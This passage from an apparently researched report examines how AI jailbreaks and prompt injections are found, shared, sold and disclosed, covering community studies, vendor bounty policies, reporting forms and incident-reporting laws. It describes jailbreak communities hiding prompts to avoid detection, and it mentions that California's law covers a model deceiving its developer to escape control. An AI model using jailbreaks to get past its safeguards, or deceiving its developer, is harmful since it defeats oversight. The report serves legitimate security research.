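The reporting lag was about five months, much longer than the 45 days that CERT/CC would have allowed, or Project Zero's 90. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune that this was on the high side. He said it had taken time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain prompt injection to them, since this kind of flaw was unfamiliar.

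EchoLeak received a CVE identifier partly because Microsoft had recently changed its practice. Until mid-2024, the company generally did not issue CVE identifiers for flaws in its online services if customers had nothing to install. Chat assistants run almost entirely on the developer's servers, so a developer that still follows the older practice can fix a serious prompt injection flaw without leaving any public record.

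### Where jailbreaks fit badly

A patch for the messaging app either stops the malicious photo or doesn't, but a fix for a jailbreak may be only partial, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. A jailbreak may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, so if a developer cuts its success rate from 50% to 2%, the finder and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether it is fixed.

Project Zero's new policy could avoid this problem, though Silvanovich wrote it for ordinary software. Her team often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, particularly when the code ran on servers that outsiders couldn't inspect. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date. A finder could apply the same rule to a jailbreak and publish on day 90, whatever its success rate by then. That would settle the date, but it could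 give attackers a method that still works and that the developer may never fully block.

Jailbreaks also tend to work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies receiving reports of AI flaws do not share them with other companies by default, so the finder has to contact every affected developer. Software security has coordinators who can do this, but AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to have heard of them.

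Conventional computing also has shared flaws without a complete fix. Spectre and Meltdown were weaknesses in the design of processors from several manufacturers. The finders told the companies in mid-2017, the public learned about them in January 2018, and the early repairs were partial and slowed some computers down. Project Zero made an exception to its 90-day rule for them, one of only five in 12 years according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The software process can therefore handle such a flaw occasionally, with a lot of special treatment, but jailbreaks appear far too often for each one to be an exception.

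Harmful content is harder to score with CVSS. A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may not have exposed private data, altered records or stopped a service. A strict scorer would then answer "none" to all three of CVSS's questions about damage, and the formula would give a score of zero, however dangerous the explanation was. A jailbreak that produces a rude limerick would also score zero. This is one reason people have proposed a separate severity scale for jailbreaks.

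### Separate rules, or the same rules for the same harm

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out both sides of the argument over whether AI needs its own disclosure rules. The argument for separate rules is that AI vulnerabilities exploit learned patterns instead of written code, and may involve harms, such as abusive text, that security engineers traditionally didn't plan for. If a policy never mentions AI, a finder has to guess whether the vendor wants to hear about AI vulnerabilities.

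The reply is that only the outcome of an attack matters. Customers whose data is stolen are equally badly off whether the attacker exploited a database command or a sentence addressed to a chatbot. On this view, EchoLeak was an ordinary data leak with an unusual cause, and Microsoft was right to give it an ordinary CVE number.

The reply is convincing for prompt injections that steal data or take control of a system. It is much weaker for jailbreaks, because its list of outcomes that count as security failures was drawn up for software that doesn't generate text. Someone who cares only about outcomes should care a great deal about a model that gives real help to a poisoner. They would have to add dangerous content to the list and find new ways to measure it, which is most of what the advocates of separate rules are asking for.

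Vendors' current policies make a similar distinction. Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases but jailbreaking in only 27%. A finder whose report is out of scope may have less reason to keep quiet, with no deadline to offer the vendor and no advisory to wait for. The lag for out-of-scope jailbreaks may be shorter than EchoLeak's because the finder posts them online, but journalists then have to judge the severity themselves.

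The two jailbreaks in the 2025 note from the CERT Coordination Center did go through the software process, with mixed results. CERT/CC took 50 days, close to its normal 45, although X had received only 17 days' notice. The note has no CVSS score or CVE identifier, even though CERT/CC's policy is to get an identifier for every eligible vulnerability it coordinates. The note's form records whether each vendor is affected, and six of the seven are listed as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. DeepSeek, the seventh, is listed as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's text names it among the services on which that jailbreak worked.

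## Studies of the communities that find and share jailbreaks

People post many jailbreaks on forums and chat servers instead of reporting them to a vendor's security team. Researchers can collect these posts and note when each jailbreak appeared. These collections are the best evidence of when practitioners first knew about a jailbreak.

### Tracing 1,405 jailbreaks across the web

The 1,405 jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 that Shen and colleagues studied came from 803 user accounts and made up about 9% of the 15,140 prompts they collected. They gathered the prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified the jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels. On the main ChatGPT forum, for example, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak", while on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they treated every post as a candidate. Two of the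 researchers then reviewed the prompts.

Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one jailbreak. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly switched from targeting GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

People copy jailbreaks and change them, so one jailbreak may exist in dozens of versions. To track these versions, the researchers measured how many single-character changes it takes to turn one prompt into another. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one. They linked every pair of prompts that scored above 0.5 for similarity, then used an algorithm that found 131 tightly linked clusters. The paper calls these clusters "communities", but they are groups of similar prompts, not people.

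About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, using two sources over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work and stop sharing the others, although a jailbreak might also spread because it is easy to copy.

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, 23 days later on average. The earliest large group of jailbreaks, built around the "DAN" prompt, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later.

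A group the researchers named "Anarchy" spread much more slowly. It started on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found people explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers last saw the group 159 days after it first appeared, so anyone who watched only Reddit would have seen just the final two and a half weeks.

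These figures measure how long jailbreaks took to spread from one sharing site to another, not how long they took to be reported. Shen and colleagues did not look at when the press or officials noticed them, and a journalist who read Reddit could have written about a jailbreak before it reached any of the websites. The figures do show how much a lag's start date depends on where a researcher looks. Dating jailbreaks by their first appearance on a website would underestimate the average reporting lag by about three weeks, and the lag for Anarchy by more than three months.

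Five jailbreaks worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the text of the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. This does not show that OpenAI left a known hole open for eight months. To make the tests repeatable, the researchers used versions of the two models from March 2023, and the jailbreak may have stopped working on the live version of ChatGPT well before the 240 days were over.

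These results are now out of date, and the pattern was already changing during the study. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and two of the newest large groups appeared on only one website. The 23-day delay between Reddit and the websites matters little once people post on the websites first.

### How fast jailbreaks change

If jailbreaks change quickly, a late newspaper article will describe something that nobody uses any more. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, studied how quickly jailbreaks change in order to build a filter that keeps up with new attacks. Their data from February to December 2023 contain 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests.

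About 3,000 of those attempts are simulated. The researchers had no record of which jailbreaks people used each day, so they took 76 different jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for the jailbreaks that worked. They then drew ten at random for each day. Half of the draws imitated novices by favoring jailbreaks with many votes, and the other half imitated experienced users by favoring those that were gaining votes quickly.

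A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained the filter every week on its own past judgments, with no further human labelling, it missed about 0.3% over the whole period. Jailbreaks were therefore changing gradually enough for weekly retraining to keep up, although a fixed filter fell behind. On this evidence, an article from December 2023 about a jailbreak from the summer would still have given readers a fair idea of what people were using.

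The simulation may make the change look slower than it was, because it draws its attempts repeatedly from the same 76 jailbreaks and is bound to contain a lot of repetition. The data are also unsuitable for measuring delay. The researchers treated the day a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it first appeared, although some people must have known about it earlier to vote for it.

Piet and colleagues also rechecked the jailbreaks in the data that Shen and colleagues had released. They kept only about 900 of the 2,674 that remained after removing duplicates as universal jailbreaks. They threw out 1,036 at once because most were long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Others were harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, or close to harmless.

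They started from a larger set than the 1,405 jailbreaks in the original paper, so that number should not be cut by two thirds. The original labelling was also careful. Three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The two teams' results differed mainly because they defined jailbreaks differently. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write one kind of forbidden story is a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it is far less dangerous than a universal one. A count of jailbreaks in circulation can therefore fall a lot when researchers check what each one can do.

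### Where people share jailbreaks now

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues used automated software to monitor Reddit, Discord, X, the code-sharing site GitHub and several security forums from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, and they tested each in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Where the software found the prompt | Share of the 198 prompts | Attempts that produced harmful content |
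|---|---|---|
| Discord | 43% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 31% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 18% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 8% | 1.7% |

The paper describes Discord as the source of 43% of "first-seen" jailbreaks, which is more than its data can show. The data come from a single snapshot, which records where the software found each prompt but not whether someone had posted it elsewhere earlier. The paper also states that online communities often find weaknesses weeks or months before formal security assessments do. A measurement of that delay would be valuable evidence, but the paper only cites earlier work for the claim.

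Gasmi and colleagues scored the prompts for risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They take this as a sign that people keep the really dangerous jailbreaks private. That may well be true, but the score is poor evidence for it, because a third of the score depends on how widely a community has adopted the prompt. A dangerous jailbreak that only three people knew about would score low on that third because it was secret.

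PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the main public meeting places for jailbreakers, which had grown from about 13,500 members in the 2023 study to more than 229,000. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site, but the exact reason for the ban has not been confirmed. Many members moved to Discord. X also announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, noticed the change.

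Bans like these may lengthen the reporting delay. A journalist could read the Reddit forum without joining anything, but on Discord she has to know which server to look for and get an invitation. The ban also makes it impossible to repeat the 2023 study on the same sources.

People who jailbreak AI models use different sites for different stages of their work, according to Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that they come across jailbreaks on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. The researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said they promote their work on X, but he called this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

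Other security companies also point to Telegram. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted more than 13.6 million posts advertising AI services there in one October, over twice as many as in September, and only 10,339 on Reddit. The count covers AI services of all kinds and includes repeat posts of the same advert, so it shows where the sellers are but doesn't measure how many jailbreaks they have.

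Jailbreak sellers and their customers follow new models closely. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (ZeroFox, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking user was posting about Claude Fable 5 on a dark-web forum the day after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. ZeroFox, which sells threat monitoring, also found people on Telegram offering jailbreaks for older Claude models. It calls the jailbreaks "alleged" and warns that it cannot always verify what it reports.

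### What 28 jailbreakers told interviewers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked 28 people why they post about jailbreaks. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, students, an artist, employees of Microsoft and Google, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Only four of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

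The interviews lasted nearly an hour on average, and the researchers invited people to share their screens and attack a model as they talked. They used grounded theory, a method for building a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags, such as "curiosity" or "responsible disclosure", and sorted the tags into broader categories. They stopped at 28 people because new interviews were adding little to those categories.

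This method is good for discovering what motives exist but not for measuring how common they are. Inie and colleagues avoid exact numbers and use "many", for instance, to mean seven to thirteen people.

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted people to understand that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control, and that they would break down immediately against a clever opponent. A few did it for a living, and another hoped to be hired to do it. Having an audience was also part of the pleasure. One interviewee's tweet about getting ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached 100,000 people.

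The people in this group openly borrowed each other's prompts, improved them and posted the results, and several refused credit for ideas that weren't theirs. Only one remembered being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and that had happened once. According to Inie and colleagues, public demonstrations of weaknesses appeared within hours whenever a major company released a new model. Developers consulted the collections that a few prolific users kept. A journalist could have found out about jailbreaks like these with hardly any delay, and the developer got no earlier notice.

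The interviewees also mentioned an invitation-only group on the messaging service Slack for people at any company who tested models for a living. Testers at several rival developers could therefore learn of a weakness without the public hearing about it. The paper doesn't cover what the group's members told each other, or whether they withheld anything from the rest of the community.

Most interviewees kept no orderly record of their attacks. They had notes in various apps and screenshots scattered around the internet, and many felt they ought to be more disciplined. This makes jailbreaks hard to date, because even the person who found one may not know when it first worked.

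Several interviewees also doubted that the examples getting the most press attention were the most harmful. Newspapers favored stories about chatbots that said something offensive. The interviewees most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking, and how easy it is to break into any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. If they were right, early readers learned about jailbreaks promptly but got a poor idea of the danger.

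The openness of this community partly reflects how the researchers chose it. They looked for people who posted a lot, and their definition of red teaming requires people to share what they find and to mean no harm. They would therefore have missed anyone who kept a jailbreak secret and excluded criminals.

### Why people publish, hoard or sell

People who want a reputation have good reason to publish quickly. Developers keep updating their models, so a working jailbreak may soon fail, and somebody else may post the same idea first. The interviewees who wanted to warn the public had no reason to wait either. One argued that people had to know about prompt injection because there were some applications they shouldn't build without a fix.

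Publishing a jailbreak can also be the easiest option. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and that most existing reporting schemes require overly broad confidentiality agreements. Someone who turns down such an agreement can post the jailbreak or keep it, but can't easily report it to the developer and publish it later, as a security researcher would with an ordinary software flaw.

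The most likely reason for the secrecy around the Anarchy prompts is that people who want to keep using a jailbreak don't want the developer to learn of it. The prompts' slow spread fits the theory that motives affect the lag, but they come from only one group. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks from Discord generally took longer to spread, and invitation-only servers would slow the spread a little even if nobody asked for secrecy. Secrets are also hard to keep on a server full of strangers, because anyone there can copy a prompt and paste it elsewhere, as somebody had done with the Anarchy prompts after 109 days.

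Criminals who sell services that write malicious code or phishing emails have to advertise them to some extent. Some of these services are ordinary public models with a jailbreak applied. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington tested such services and found that most weren't very effective, according to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of their work. The services were also far cheaper than traditional malware.

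A seller has to tell customers that a jailbreak exists without showing them how it works, which makes fraud easy. Cisco Talos' *cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes scams as common among people selling criminal AI models. Researchers who monitor these markets see the same adverts as customers. If a security company reports an advertised jailbreak and a newspaper repeats the report, readers may be alarmed by something that never worked, and early reporting would then mislead people more than late reporting.

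### People and findings that these studies miss

Most people who try to get round a chatbot's refusals probably never post anything about it. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. Just over a third of the 3,270 people they screened used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users in the final sample, about a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information.

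That is roughly one UK adult in eleven, compared with the 803 accounts in the 2023 study. But the survey defined jailbreaking very broadly. Someone who was refused a harmless request and asked again more politely might count. The survey also asked about attempts, so it doesn't show how many people succeeded. Still, it suggests that many users could know about a weakness before anybody described it on a forum.

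Chat logs can reveal some of this unposted activity. Piet and colleagues searched a public collection of real conversations for harmless requests and found 54 jailbreaks among them. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million conversations from jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots, yet wrote that how jailbreaks originate and evolve in practice was still largely unexplored. Developers hold the biggest collections of logs and seldom let outsiders read them.

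The studies leave out private groups and can't show how much they miss. Shen and colleagues saw the requests for secrecy around Anarchy only because those requests were posted on a server the researchers had managed to join. The 142 days therefore come from a case where secrecy failed, and jailbreaks may stay secret for much longer in groups that researchers can't join.

These studies also largely leave out professional testers, who may know about the most severe weaknesses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Most of the hobbyists interviewed in 2022 and 2023 spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. If that is still typical, forums will contain mostly 10-minute jailbreaks, while the most severe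 ones will mainly appear in confidential reports to developers and governments.

Language is another limit. Gasmi and colleagues searched only public forums in English, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may circulate elsewhere. A search like this might date a jailbreak from the day somebody translated it, even if it had been common knowledge on a Chinese or Arabic forum for six months. Security companies cover some of the places that such searches miss. For BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026*, analysts read more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. But the companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and outsiders usually can't check their data.

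Some of the jailbreaks in these collections may never have worked. Shen and colleagues noticed that commenters often discussed whether a jailbreak was any good. In the tests by Gasmi and colleagues, only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, although the 71 alterations may have spoiled some prompts that worked in their original form. If a post from March claims that a jailbreak works, but nobody gets it to work until June, counting from March makes the lag three months too long. To check whether it worked in March, a researcher would have to try the original prompt on the model as it was then, and developers often withdraw old versions.

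## Audits of the channels for reporting AI flaws

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to report it has to work out where to send it, whether the developer wants it, and whether sending it could get them banned or sued. Researchers have checked how easy this is by reading companies' policies and comparing their reporting forms. More than a third of AI companies have no public address for such reports, so many finders would give up early.

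### What 264 companies will accept

Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors, companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They chose them from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid including companies merely because they advertised AI. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, where companies offer to pay for reports of flaws. They also searched the web and the standard text files in which websites list where to report problems, then checked the company's own site.

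The researchers found no channel for 96 companies, or 36% of those audited. They may have missed a few, but a hobbyist who spent a few hours looking would probably have missed them too. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy but offered no money, and 8% gave little more than an email address.

The researchers then split the 168 policies they had found into sections and searched them for mentions of AI. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products. The researchers divided those companies' text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

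Developers of the underlying models did best, with about half mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among companies selling data science platforms, 68% had no channel. Someone who finds a flaw in a famous chatbot can therefore usually report it, but a small company's app may have no reporting channel. The small company may also run its app on another developer's model without naming that developer.

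The policies were much friendlier to some flaws than to others:

| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 | 14% |

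The 27% for jailbreaking is three of the 11 policies that mentioned it. The other 37 companies that mentioned AI didn't say whether they wanted reports of jailbreaks. The three that wanted them were about 6% of the companies that mentioned AI and 1% of the whole sample. With only 11 policies, one company changing its position would move the 27% figure by nine percentage points.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

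### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google's explanation was that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. This is reasonable when a pupil tricks an AI maths tutor into giving away an answer, but less convincing when a user gets the model to write a phishing email, because the victim is someone else.

OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Meta objected that some results "cannot consistently be reproduced". GitHub accepted a low risk to keep its product usable. Across the excluded kinds of AI flaw, eight companies complained that finders couldn't show enough harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected.

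OpenAI's point is the strongest of these. A company can repair an ordinary bug it pays for, but people can invent jailbreaks much faster than a developer can retrain a model. Paying for every jailbreak could be expensive and achieve little. Still, a developer that can't remove a weakness can use a report to watch for the attack or improve a filter. It can also pay only for the worst cases, as Anthropic did by focusing a bounty on universal jailbreaks. Meta's objection is weaker, since a finder can report that an attack worked on 12 of 50 attempts.

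Companies may still read reports that are out of scope for a bounty. Eight companies, including OpenAI, offered a separate form or address for reporting AI problems but paid nothing for these reports. Of 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 used the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws, and four paid less.

The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to any one company's rules today. For example, a new bounty opened after the June 2026 order suspending Claude Fable 5.

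### Did the policies come late?

Piao and colleagues also asked whether companies addressed AI vulnerabilities after academics wrote about them or the press reported them. They dated 205 AI-related changes to the 48 companies' policies using archived copies. They compared these changes with several hundred papers from four security conferences and 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents involved companies in the sample and ran to the end of 2024.

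The policies appear to have come after both the research and the incidents. Academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and the incidents began in 2012. The earliest policy change the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor told bounty hunters that it did not want reports about its AI. In 2016, academics published the first attack for copying a model through its public interface, but no company explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The years 2023 and 2024 accounted for 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers, but 70% of the mentions of AI in policies.

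The gap seems much shorter for chatbots, although one of the dates behind that conclusion looks wrong. The paper dates a note on prompt injection by Asana, a project management software company, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. The term came into use for language models only in September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison used it. Asana may have added the note later, or used the term to mean something different.

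Even with perfect dates, the comparison would not measure the reporting lag. A policy change shows when a company wrote something down, but the company may already have been accepting reports of such flaws and fixing them for years under a general promise to protect customers' data, or testing its models privately. Many companies had no chatbot for people to test before 2023. The incidents from 2012 were not early examples of jailbreaks, so it is odd to count the years from them.

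The comparison is more useful for showing which problems companies ask about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the database depends heavily on news stories, and journalists are more likely to notice a false claim about an election than a data leak that a company quietly fixed. But a user who notices a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions will often find that the security team's form doesn't cover that kind of problem.

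### Sending one report to everybody

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms, each with its own definitions and rules about what she can publish. Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous. Some AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

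The forms also collect little information that would help measure delay. Only Google and CERT/CC asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to. The organisations that receive reports said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. It would also help establish when the reporting lag began, since a jailbreak may have been on Reddit for days before it is reported.

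The researchers designed FLARE-AI to replace the five forms with one. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because such material can be illegal even to possess, a yes to the last question ends the report and brings up advice on which authority to contact. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30.

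The system then uses the answers to suggest recipients. If the reporter names a model, the list includes its developer along with relevant security agencies and incident databases. She can send the same report to all the recipients she selects, or download it and send it herself. By default the system keeps no copy. The report is in a format that software can read, so a recipient doesn't have to retype it.

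The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. These trials showed where the form was confusing, but not whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, which the researchers leave for later work. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that receive such reports, including Google and the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon. This probably helped them design something recipients would accept, but it makes an independent trial more important.

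A shared reporting system could help other developers hear about a jailbreak sooner. It is less certain whether the public would also hear sooner. If five companies receive the report on the same day, the finder may have to wait for the slowest of them before publishing. Sending the report to more companies also makes it more likely to leak. Developers could still fail to act on the reports they receive.

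### The promise not to sue

A good reporting form does not help much if people are afraid to use it. Testing safeguards usually involves asking a model for things that its terms of use forbid, so a developer could close the tester's account, which might end a research project, or threaten legal action.

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, called for safe harbours, standard reports, and a way to pass those reports from an app's maker to the developer of the model inside it. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar call for safe harbours.

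Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of those that didn't. That is roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the sample. Companies with longer and more careful policies were more likely to include almost everything, from response times to a list of excluded flaws, so the difference doesn't mean that adding a paragraph about AI makes a company more likely to offer safe harbour.

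The clauses also leave "good faith" open to interpretation. It is fairly clear that a researcher who uses her own test account and reports the result the next morning is acting in good faith, but less clear if she publishes a working jailbreak after three unanswered emails. A promise by the app's maker may also not cover her if the developer of the underlying model bans her.

### When an evaluator gives no warning

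Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that tests AI systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, sets out when the laboratory will warn a developer before publishing a flaw. Companies that receive reports write most disclosure policies, whereas this one comes from an organization that reports flaws.

Transluce treats a flaw as a "security vulnerability" if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Ordinary software flaws can qualify, as can a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer about these flaws first. If the system is already public, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. This deadline is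 longer than CERT/CC's 45 days and shorter than Project Zero's current 90.

Most of what Transluce finds is in a separate category, "behavioural flaws", which includes sycophancy, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to users' mental health problems. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any warning. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make the fix in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or harm it.

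Secrecy about a flaw in a messaging app can protect users while the vendor writes a patch. It protects almost nobody when the flaw is that a chatbot flatters people in a mental health crisis, because there is no attacker to exploit it. A parent choosing between two chatbots would benefit from knowing about this flaw immediately, so the best reporting delay in such a case may be close to zero.

The boundary between the two categories is less clear. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition requires a specific and feasible fix, which a universal jailbreak may not have. Under a strict reading, a developer would sometimes get less warning of the most dangerous jailbreaks than of an ordinary bug. Transluce can avoid this by using its exception for information that would mainly help attackers, which lets it withhold details indefinitely.

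Two other exceptions can shorten or lengthen the delay. Transluce may refuse advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or habitually retaliates against researchers, so a developer that threatens testers could first learn of its flaws from public reports. But when Transluce signs a confidentiality agreement in return for special access to a system, the agreement may override the policy, and the public could wait longest for findings from the testers with the best access.

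Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI that requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a network of independent evaluators working in the public interest. Staff of METR, another nonprofit evaluator, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so it places no obligations on a hobbyist on Discord or a developer's own testing team.

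### What the law makes companies report

Companies can ignore voluntary arrangements, so a legal duty might get them to disclose weaknesses they would rather not discuss. But the laws passed so far mostly concern incidents.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A code of practice that developers can sign to help show compliance sets deadlines for those reports.

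California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful AI models, and New York's RAISE Act covers the larger of these developers. California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term includes a death or injury that follows the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely.

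| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | National authority | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act and code, powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No routine publication |
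| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |

Not all of these duties apply yet. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's is due to follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's duty for powerful general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, in some cases until August 2028.

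If a tester found a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, but nobody had used it, none of the four duties in the table would require a report, since no one had died and the model hadn't deceived its developer. The duties probably wouldn't have required a report of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, either, since Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

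Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A severe enough jailbreak could require an update, but the developer decides whether it does. The update goes to officials, and the code doesn't require anyone to tell the public promptly.

Other rules may reveal weaknesses indirectly. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the EU code also requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits and publish summaries. These audits check whether a developer complies with the law, so an auditor might establish that a company handles jailbreak reports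 properly without naming any jailbreaks. A new European technical standard, ETSI EN 304 223, makes managing vulnerabilities a basic expectation for AI systems in use, but HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* notes that it isn't itself a legal requirement. HackerOne runs bug bounties, so it has an interest in companies taking the standard seriously.

### A clearinghouse for different flaws

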